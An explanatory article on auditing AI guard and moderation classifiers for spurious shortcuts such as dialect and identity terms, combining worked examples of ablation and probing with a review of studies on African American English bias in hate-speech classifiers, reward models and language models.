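# Auditing AI guard and moderation classifiers for spurious shortcuts using internal features

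## Guard classifiers, shortcuts and internal features

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels the prompts people send to an AI system, or the system's answers, as safe or unsafe so that the operator can block the unsafe ones. Guards are a type of moderation classifier. Moderation classifiers label text for toxicity, hate or other breaches of policy, on social platforms as well as in AI systems. Developers train them on large collections of labelled examples. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the labels, even one that has little to do with harm, so a guard can treat a dialect, the name of a religion or a stock phrase as evidence that a text is dangerous.

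Auditors usually look for spurious shortcuts by running test sentences through a classifier and counting its mistakes. When developers publish a guard's weights, an auditor can also inspect the numbers the guard computes before it produces a verdict. It is an empirical question whether inspecting these numbers reveals faults that test sentences miss, and whether it helps repair them.

### What a guard reads and returns

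Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released with open weights in August 2026, is a fair example of a current guard. It has three billion parameters and runs on a single 16GB graphics card. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes an input with three fields. The instruction sets the context and strictness. The query asks one yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The document is what the guard judges, which can be a user's prompt, a model's response, the two together, or an image. The operator writes the query, and so states the policy in plain language each time the guard runs. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the guard is designed this way because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

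Other guards have fixed categories. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine for Qwen3Guard, including "Unethical Acts", which covers discrimination, hate speech, insults and defamation, among other things. Meta's Llama Guard 3 applies fourteen hazard categories and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated. Mozilla.ai's version of the tool produces no numerical score, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*.

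Shieldstral does produce one. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every word or word fragment it might write next. Shieldstral keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, as the right-hand form shows. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Calvi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, above which the "yes" logit is larger than the "no" logit.

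### The threshold and the two errors

A guard can flag harmless text (a false positive) or let harmful text through (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two methods to choose the threshold. The balanced setting maximises the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through. The pessimistic setting places the threshold at the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so that the guard catches every one of them. A single harmful text with a score of 0.08 would then lower the threshold to 0.08 for all inputs. Developers can also use different thresholds for different types of input. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

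The choice of which verdicts count as unsafe can matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared fourteen open guards on 79,331 texts. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has a middle verdict, "controversial", which the study counted first as safe and then as unsafe. With the same weights, the switch raised recall, the share of harmful texts caught, from 47% to 84%. It lowered precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, from 89% to 69%. These figures imply that false positives rose from about 7% of harmless texts to 46%.

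Harsh and colleagues think this trade is worth making because they consider a miss more damaging than a false positive. Whether it is depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. More than half of the texts in their benchmark are harmful. In a stream of 100,000 messages of which 1,000 are harmful, the same error rates would catch about 370 more harmful messages and block nearly 39,000 more harmless ones. Everyday messages are probably easier to classify than the ones in this benchmark, so the actual number of extra blocks would be lower. Every harmless text in the benchmark also comes from a collection whose labels derive from the scores of Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. If a guard has the same bias as Perspective, its biased judgments will count as correct.

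An average also hides which users' prompts are wrongly flagged. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another open guard, generates separate training examples for two kinds of harmless prompt. Some are close to a dangerous topic and differ from harmful prompts only in intent, while others are ordinary requests about school, work or daily life. A false positive on a question about household poisons is understandable, but a guard that flags a recipe request because of the dialect it is written in is relying on a cue that should have no effect.

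### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout would never have exposed this, since location, shape and even the number of white pixels all give the right answer there. They add that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", because people expect shape to matter but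 nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location.

In a guard classifier, a shortcut is a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. The policy determines the label, taking the place of people's expectations about shape.

Some cues have nothing to do with harm. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 a profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, in England, from signing up for AOL because of four letters in the town's name. Trained classifiers can also learn irrelevant cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised individual hospitals, for example from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and predicted pneumonia from each hospital's usual rate. Other cues are associated with harm but are not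 enough to establish it. The names of weapons, for example, appear in both threats and history homework. Finally, some cues are part of what the policy forbids. A classifier meant to detect threats should base its verdict on whether the text contains one, so relying heavily on that cue is not a shortcut.

A neutral identity term such as "Muslim" is harmless in itself, but it predicts the label in many datasets because hateful text usually names its target. The word alone should not change the verdict when a guard is asked about harm in general. If the query is about hate towards a religious group, the word should affect the verdict, but only in combination with hostility. A guard that flags "my Muslim neighbour bakes bread" is relying on a shortcut under either query.

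It is harder to judge whether a guard is using a shortcut when it flags reclaimed slurs. Members of a group may use a word affectionately among themselves that outsiders use to insult them. The word correlates strongly with harm, and a short message may not show who is speaking to whom, so raising the score can be reasonable given the limited evidence. The case for calling it a shortcut is much stronger when the guard flags the text even though the rest of it makes the friendly use clear. The policy also matters, because if the guard only has to detect whether the text contains a slur, the word alone is sufficient evidence.

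Most policies clearly prohibit insulting a person. Qwen3Guard's categories explicitly include insults, as does the taxonomy behind Shieldstral's synthetic training data. But a text can repeat insulting words without insulting anyone, as in "he called me a worthless idiot and I cried." Under the definition of a shortcut, whether a cue qualifies therefore depends on what the policy forbids, what else the text contains, and whether the model relies on the cue.

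Calvi and colleagues report that many public safety datasets label some safe samples as unsafe and some unsafe samples as safe. They used a language model to filter the data, discarding samples where it disagreed with the label. This filter misses errors that the language model shares with the annotators. If annotators tend to mark a dialect as offensive, a guard can reproduce their labels and still have learned a shortcut, as judged against the policy.

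### Hidden states, directions and ablation

Reliance is the hardest part of the definition to establish, and internal features bear on it most directly. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and revises them layer by layer. The list that it holds for a piece of text at a given layer is the hidden state, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Much research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that texts with the concept lie further along it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, describe a simple way to find one: average the hidden states of texts that have the concept, average those of texts that lack it, and compare the two averages. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction. A direction of this kind, or a component of the model that responds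 to a recognisable property, is an internal feature. (Concept activation vectors are directions learned from an auditor's own examples, and sparse autoencoders extract large numbers of features without a list of concepts to start from.)

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that one number measures how threatening a text is and the other is 1 for African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 0 for mainstream American English. "He be working late" and "he usually works late" mean the same thing, because "be" marks a habit in African American English. They form a matched pair: two texts with one meaning that differ only in the cue under test. Now take two imaginary guards with identical hidden states and different final steps:

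Guard A: z_yes − z_no = 2 × threat − 2

Guard B: z_yes − z_no = 2 × threat + 4 × dialect − 2

| Text | Hidden state (threat, dialect) | Score, guard A | Score, guard B | Guard B after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mainstream American English | (0.5, 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Harmless, African American English | (0.5, 1) | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Threat, mainstream American English | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
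| Threat, African American English | (2, 1) | 0.88 | above 0.99 | 0.88 |

At a threshold of 0.5, guard A classifies all four texts correctly, while guard B blocks the harmless sentence in African American English. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because guard B scores that sentence higher than the threat in mainstream American English. Both guards would score perfectly on a test set that contained no harmless African American English.

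The last column shows an ablation, which switches a feature off to see how the verdict changes. The average hidden state of the two African American English texts is (1.25, 1), and that of the other two is (1.25, 0). Subtracting gives the dialect direction, w = (0, 1). To remove it from a hidden state h, the auditor subtracts the part of h that lies along w, using a formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey:

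h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

For the harmless African American English sentence, this changes (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0). Guard B's score falls from 0.95 to 0.27 and its verdict flips. Guard A's scores do not change.

The result is reliable only if the direction captures dialect alone. Suppose the auditor had collected threats in African American English and harmless texts in mainstream American English. The difference between the averages would be (1.5, 1), which mixes dialect with threat. Removing that direction from the mainstream American English threat would change (2, 0) to roughly (0.62, −0.92), and guard A's score would drop from 0.88 to 0.32. The auditor would conclude that guard A depends on dialect, even though it ignores dialect. Matched pairs avoid this mistake because both texts in a pair carry the same amount of threat, so the threat cancels when the averages are subtracted.

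### Encoding a property without using it

The hidden states of guards A and B hold the dialect in the same place. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the hidden states, would identify the dialect perfectly in both guards, though only guard B uses it. Researchers call a property that can be read this way encoded or decodable. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the gap between encoding and use as a main limitation of probing, because a probe can show that hidden states correlate with a property but not that the model uses the property in its predictions.

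Real classifiers encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either whether a message was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the author's race, which an earlier project had inferred from wording and location, did not help with either task. A probe still recovered the race label from the hidden states with 64.5% accuracy for the sentiment task and 71.5% for the mention task, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers skewed the data so that race did help, the figures rose to 73.5% and 73.8%. Elazar and Goldberg infer that text classifiers likely condition on such attributes. The experiment with balanced data gives little support for that, because using race would not have helped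 those networks predict their labels. An auditor could not tell from a probe accuracy of about 72% alone whether a network had been trained on balanced or skewed data.

If a hidden state contains no information about a property, nothing computed from that hidden state can depend on the property. But it is hard to show that the information is absent. Elazar and Goldberg also trained networks against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict race from the hidden states while the first learns to make that prediction fail. On the sentiment task, the adversary ended at chance accuracy, but a newly trained probe still reached 56%.

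Experiments that intervene on hidden states show directly that a probe can read information the model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) concerns small models trained on strings of nested brackets, a task simple enough for the researchers to compute the correct mechanism. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack, which must be closed next. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers cut the attention link that carries the top of the stack. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result in a language model, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Ablating features chosen partly by how they activate on actual text changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases.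 Ablating the features whose directions were closest to the probe's changed it only about a third as often.

Evidence that a model uses a property therefore has to come from intervening on that property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden state and measures how the prediction changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the checks for such a test. The property must be present to begin with, removing it must reduce performance more than removing the same amount of random information does, and putting it back should restore performance. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold redundant copies of the same information or reach the same output by another path.

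Shieldstral's developers paired texts that attack one group with queries about unrelated groups, for which the correct answer is "no". To answer correctly, the guard has to register which group a text names. An auditor should therefore expect to find identity features in Shieldstral, and finding them would not be evidence of bias.

### What an internal audit could add

An auditor can expose Guard B's reliance on dialect without access to its weights, by comparing its scores on one matched pair of texts. The test takes little effort, but somebody first has to suspect dialect. Precautions during training have the same limit. The Qwen Team wrote safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb", so that Qwen3Guard would not learn to treat the verb "make" as dangerous. Such pairs protect against the cues their writers had in mind. An auditor who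 instead listed the features that push a guard towards "unsafe", and read the texts in which each is active, might find a cue that nobody had thought to test.

Internal features might also provide evidence of why a guard reached its verdict. Matched pairs are rarely perfect in practice. Rewriting a message in another dialect tends to change its length, tone and some of its vocabulary, and any of these could change the score. Ablating a well-constructed dialect feature while leaving the text alone could help separate the effect of dialect from the others. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that two models with the same outputs may compute them differently, one from features that hold up in new conditions and the other from brittle shortcuts, and that behavioural tests may not reveal the difference until something fails in use.

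Both kinds of evidence require reading and altering the model's hidden states. Anyone can do this with Shieldstral, whose licence permits free use and modification. If a company offers a guard only as an online service, outsiders can see only its outputs, so an audit of its hidden states must be done by the company or by someone it gives access to.

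## African American English in hate-speech labels and in later models

Real classifiers have behaved like the imaginary guard B, which blocked a harmless sentence because of its dialect. Two research groups trained classifiers on public collections of labelled tweets and found that the classifiers flagged African American English far more often than mainstream American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the gap to the tweets' labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found it in classifiers trained on five different datasets.

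### Estimating dialect and counting errors

The tweets had no dialect labels, so both groups estimated dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and others published in 2016. Blodgett's team took tweets with a known location, looked up the racial make-up of each neighbourhood in the US census, and learned which words were associated with each population. The model estimates how much of a new tweet's wording is typical of each group. It cannot identify the author's race, since many Black Americans don't write in African American English and some other people do. Because the model works from vocabulary, a swear word that is common in Black neighbourhoods raises both the dialect estimate and the chance of an "offensive" label, which could explain part of any link between the two.

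Sap and colleagues worked mainly with two datasets. In 2017, Thomas Davidson and others published a set of 24,783 tweets that crowd workers had labeled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. In 2018, Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published a set of about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. In the Davidson dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label and a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, its correlation with "abusive" was about 0.35.

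They then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its verdicts with the annotators' labels on tweets it had not seen.

| Training data | Classifier's mistake | African American English | Mainstream American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | Wrongly answers "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson dataset | Wrongly answers "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta dataset | Wrongly answers "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
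| Founta dataset | Wrongly answers "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers flagged too much African American English and too little mainstream American English. Each rate covers all tweets that annotators had not assigned to the class being measured, so the 46.3% probably includes some tweets that annotators labeled hate speech and the classifier labeled offensive.

Overall accuracy hid the problem because it was higher for the African American English tweets in the Davidson dataset (94.3%) than for the mainstream ones (87.5%). Annotators had marked so many of the African American English tweets as offensive that a classifier could do well by labeling nearly all of them offensive. The figures imply that at most about one in eight of those tweets had any other label (5.7 / 46.3 ≈ 0.12). Some of the labels may also be wrong. If annotators marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier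 that repeats their mistake is scored as correct, so the true false positive rate is probably higher.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, a check that did not depend on the dialect estimate. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by Black participants and 13.5% for tweets by white participants. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as one would expect if Black participants wrote many of their tweets in mainstream American English.

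Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word or short phrase. They applied it to samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly in African American English and 14.5 million by users whose wording was typical of white neighbourhoods.

| Training data | Label | African American English | Mainstream American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
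| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

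Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the second dataset, so their expertise on discrimination did not prevent the gap. The one clear exception was the "racism" label, which the first dataset's classifier gave less often to African American English, though it rarely gave that label to any text.

These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. Real differences in how people in the two samples write could explain part of the gap. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, first the n-word spelled with a final "a" and then "bitch". Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. With the n-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset classified 58% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of the mainstream ones.

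Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to persist, but this classifier flagged almost every tweet containing the n-word or "bitch" as either hate speech or offensive, whatever the dialect. For these tweets, the disadvantage comes almost entirely from how often the words appear in each dialect. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of the African American English tweets and 0.15% of the others, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. These differences can explain at most 3.3 percentage points of the total gap of 13.8. The rest, at least three quarters of the gap, must come from other words, other features of the dialect, or differences in content.

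### How a skewed label becomes a learned cue

A dataset can be skewed before anyone labels it. Davidson's team built the 2017 dataset by searching Twitter for words on a list of hate-speech terms. Some of those words are ordinary in African American English, so the search over-sampled the dialect, especially tweets containing those words.

Annotators then read each tweet without knowing who wrote it or for whom. Sap and colleagues tested whether that matters by asking new crowd workers about 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw an automatic estimate of its dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race, Black or white, as inferred from the dialect. Workers in the first group answered that an African American English tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. When asked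 whether the tweet offended them personally, workers said yes 26.9% of the time in the first group, 23.2% in the second and 18.0% in the third. Only the drop in the third group was statistically significant.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are harmless in African American English. Some workers may simply have applied that rule. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that not wanting to seem prejudiced could have affected the answers. The result does show that annotators label the same text differently depending on what they know about its context, but it can't establish how much of the correlation in the original datasets came from annotators and how much from the way researchers collected the tweets.

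A small calculation shows how training turns skewed labels into a cue. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmless tweets in each dialect, and annotators wrongly mark 100 of the mainstream ones and 300 of the African American English ones as offensive. A classifier computes a number, z, that it converts into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + w × dialect

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

1. With w at 0, the classifier has to give all 2,000 tweets the same score. The best choice is 0.20, because annotators marked 400 of the 2,000 as offensive.
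2. Training then adjusts w in proportion to the sum of (label − score) over the African American English tweets. That sum is 300 − 200 = 100. It is positive, so w grows.
3. Training stops when the scores match the share of "offensive" labels in each dialect, 0.10 and 0.30. This requires b = log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 and w = log(0.3/0.7) − log(0.1/0.9) = 1.35.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still lets both kinds of tweet through. Suppose it has also learned to add 1.5 to z for a mild swear word. A harmless mainstream tweet with that word then scores 0.33, and a harmless African American English tweet with it scores 0.66. The classifier blocks every harmless African American English tweet that contains the word, although annotators had mislabelled only 30% of the harmless tweets in that dialect.

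Because real classifiers have no input for dialect, training spreads its weight over words and phrases common in that dialect. To find these words, Sap and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each dataset and plotted each word's weight against its association with African American English. This is the simplest form of internal audit, since each weight belongs to a readable word. In the model trained on the Founta dataset, the words with the largest weights for "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word with a final "a". Excluding tweets that contained them lowered the correlation between dialect and "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation with "abusive" stayed about the same whichever word the researchers used to exclude tweets.

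### Swear words or grammar

If many words have this effect, an auditor needs to know what kind of words they are. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the Davidson and Founta datasets. They ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's model rated as very likely to be in African American English. They then replaced swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass", and ran the classifiers again.

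| Verdict | Original tweets | After replacing swear words |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson dataset) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson dataset) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta dataset) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta dataset) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this part of the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They broadly confirmed the effect but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

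Harris and colleagues describe the "offensive" class as covering any text with profanity, so relying on swear words to identify that class is not a shortcut. But when a classifier gives "bruh, you my man" and the same greeting with a reclaimed slur different labels for hate speech, it is treating the slur as proof of hostility. The fall from 27.9% to 5.5% suggests that the classifier trained on the Founta dataset did this often.

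Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of four grammatical features of African American English: auxiliary verbs ("we was", "finna"), aspect markers ("he be"), markers before the verb ("ain't", "she done") and sentence structure (mostly double negatives such as "can't nobody"). The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset classified 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets as offensive, compared with 28.3%, 27.9%, 28.7% and 25.4% of tweets in the four grammar groups, respectively. The fourth group had only 138 tweets.

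This result is weaker evidence against an effect of grammar than it looks. All 50,000 tweets were probably in African American English, so the study compared tweets with one listed feature to tweets that may have had others. The researchers never rewrote a tweet's grammar in mainstream American English while keeping its vocabulary, a test they leave to future work. The study supports the view that swear words matter a great deal, but it leaves the effect of grammar mostly unresolved.

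### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have tried training classifiers to ignore dialect instead. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020; posted online in 2025) tests two versions of the adversarial method that Elazar and Goldberg used to hide race. Here the adversary predicts dialect from the hidden states of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In the first version, training alternates between improving the adversary and changing RoBERTa so that the adversary fails. The second does both at once by reversing the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches RoBERTa.

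Neither version of the debiasing helped on a training set with equal numbers of tweets from each dialect but the Founta dataset's original mix of labels. Before debiasing, the classifier wrongly labeled 8.9% of African American English tweets and 4.5% of mainstream ones as abusive. Afterwards, the rates were 8.7% and 3.8% with the first version, and 8.9% and 4.4% with the second. Yet dialect prediction accuracy had fallen from 83% to below 35% in most runs. A predictor that does worse than chance may be predicting the same dialect every time, so its failure does not show that the hidden states no longer encoded dialect.

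Iftimie and Zinn then chose training tweets so that each label made up the same share of both dialects. In the original mix, abusive labels were more common in African American English, so any hidden state useful for predicting abuse also contained information about dialect, and the two training goals conflicted. With equal shares, debiasing reduced the difference between dialects in how often the model correctly classified normal tweets, from 20 percentage points to 13.5 with the first version and 15 with the second.

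Part of the improvement came from making more errors on mainstream tweets. The first version raised the rate of wrong "hateful" verdicts on them from 2.3% to 5.8%, and the second raised the rate of wrong "abusive" verdicts from 4.9% to 5.9%. Overall accuracy fell from 80.1% in the original classifier to 77.0% in the first version and 74.9% in the second. Most of the first version's drop came from the smaller, rebalanced training set. A developer who looked only at the gap would have missed the added errors and the lower accuracy.

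Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) had more success with an ensemble, which combined several classifiers, including one specialised in African American English. They report substantially less racial bias on several datasets, with little loss of performance. Their result shows that the failure in the RoBERTa experiment was not inevitable, but the two projects used different methods and measures, so the comparison doesn't show that ensembles are better in general.

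### Reward models

Dialect also affects reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers during its training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into African American English using rules for grammar and spelling, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher.

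Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Some of the new errors concerned safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN, but the ranking reversed in the translated version.

A second experiment compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. With the rule-based translations, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, and 11 of the 17 models scored the African American English version higher, two of them by a negligible amount. One explanation is that the models penalise awkward text, since African American English speakers in an earlier study had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at 3 out of 5. The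 comparison on human-written pairs is also imperfect, because the researchers had to score the texts without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score a response to one. The loss of accuracy was measured only on the rule-based translations, so natural African American English might produce a smaller loss.

### Language models as hate-speech classifiers

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a guard model's. They asked four language models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) to classify 3,000 sentences as hateful or not. They then either added a phrase such as "The Indian person said" or had Llama-3-8B rewrite the sentence in the dialect of one of five groups.

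| Model | Verdicts changed by African American dialect | By British dialect | By stating that the speaker is African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.4% | 12.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.1% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.5% | 10.5% | 2.3% |

In three of the four models, British dialect changed verdicts slightly more often than African American dialect. But the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of bias against one group, because it combines changes to "hateful" with changes to "not hateful". The direction of the changes is more informative. Malik and colleagues found that sentences first judged harmless were more likely to become "hateful" with African American or Jamaican markers than with markers of the other three dialects.

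The rewriting also changed more than dialect. It added a remark about having no time for mess to a sentence about putting something back after a procedure. In the British version of a threat to shoot children, the shooting became a "bashing", and a classifier should change its verdict when the threat changes. The percentages are therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of dialect alone. All four models are now old, and the two larger or newer ones were more stable.

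### Steering along a dialect direction

The earlier experiments changed texts or training, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) changed hidden states. The study covers six open language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translate 17,479 real tweets from African American English into mainstream American English and back. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the results.

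The audit first asked each model whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. The answer differed between the two dialects for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Poor translation could cause some of these differences, so the researchers also computed the agreement on a stricter set:

agreement = Pr(label of original = label of mainstream version | label of original = label of back-translation)

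This keeps only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation and back-translation, and whose back-translation the native speakers found natural. The labels still differed for 13% to 48% of these tweets. In a second test, which compared possible continuations of a tweet, all six models scored the mainstream continuation as more predictable, even when the tweet was in African American English.

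To find a dialect direction, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last word or word fragment of each text in 7,000 translated pairs. For each layer l, they averaged the difference between the two versions, as in the example of guards A and B. This average points from mainstream to African American English, and scaling it to length 1 gives v_l.

They chose which layers to change by a method called causal tracing. For 1,200 tweets, they added random noise to the model's input at the words that mark the dialect. They then restored the clean hidden state at one layer and position at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards the African American English continuation. The four layers with the largest average effect became the steering layers, each with a weight w_l in proportion to its effect. While the model runs, steering adds the direction to the hidden state at each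 of these layers:

h′ = h + β × w_l × v_l

The researchers picked the strength β for each model on a separate set of 1,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 more.

With steering, models chose the African American English continuation for an African American English tweet 18 to 24 percentage points more often. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from 39% to 58%. Choices for tweets in mainstream English changed by no more than about 3 points. Fine-tuning the models on matching continuations raised the rate by only 6 to 12 points. Native speakers also compared steered and original continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original a better match in 10%.

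Agreement between the sentiment labels of the two versions also rose, from 0.74 to 0.86 for Phi-4 and by 0.04 to 0.14 across the models. This result is the closest to moderation, but it is harder to interpret. High agreement doesn't imply accurate labels, since a model that labeled every tweet neutral would have perfect agreement. Ablation makes the hidden states of the two versions more alike, but steering adds the same vector to both and leaves the difference between them unchanged at the first steered layer. Any gain in agreement from steering must therefore arise in later computation, and the experiment doesn't show how. An auditor who wants to know whether a guard's verdict depends on dialect would learn more from ablation.

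The direction may also mix dialect with profanity if the translator tends to tone down swearing. This may not matter much for predicting text, but it would matter in a guard, because Harris and colleagues found that swear words have a large effect on hate-speech verdicts.

The July study also found that sentence structure, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", was associated with the strongest preference for mainstream continuations. Harris and colleagues found that the same features had little effect on hate-speech verdicts. Both results can be true because a model can assign a phrase a low probability without classifying it as hateful.

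### Refusals, and the missing test of a guard

One recent result seems to point the other way. Haq and Saldías (2026) report in *Dialect vs Demographics* that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", making a language model refuse less. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the openings of 2,201 Wikipedia sentences about politics, religion, race and gender, and asked it to respond in one sentence. Some requests began by stating the user's race and job. Others stated no identity but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or mainstream American English.

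| How the request signals identity | Refusals |
|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.9% |
| States that the user is white | 20.7% |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Instruction in African American English, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| Instruction in mainstream American English, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| Instruction in Singaporean English, no stated identity | 0.8% |

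Requests in African American English led to fewer refusals than requests that stated the user's identity, but not fewer than plain requests in mainstream American English. They led to 119 refusals, compared with 100 for the plain requests, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the increase under stated identity also appeared when the user was white, so adding a personal introduction had a large effect by itself. Stating that the user was Black rather than white added about 8 points.

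The study also uses "refusal" broadly. Of the 1,743 refusals in all six conditions, 38 were explicit and 1,705 were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is a natural response to half a sentence. The second model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. Requests for more context aren't evidence about how a safety filter judges dialect, though they are an inconvenience if Black users get them more often.

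These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The hate-speech classifiers classified whole tweets in African American English, often with swear words. Gemma received one fixed instruction in the dialect, without swear words, followed by the start of a sentence in mainstream American English, and its task was to answer the request rather than classify it. A single product could show both effects if its guard flags a user's dialect and the language model behind the guard readily answers requests in that dialect.

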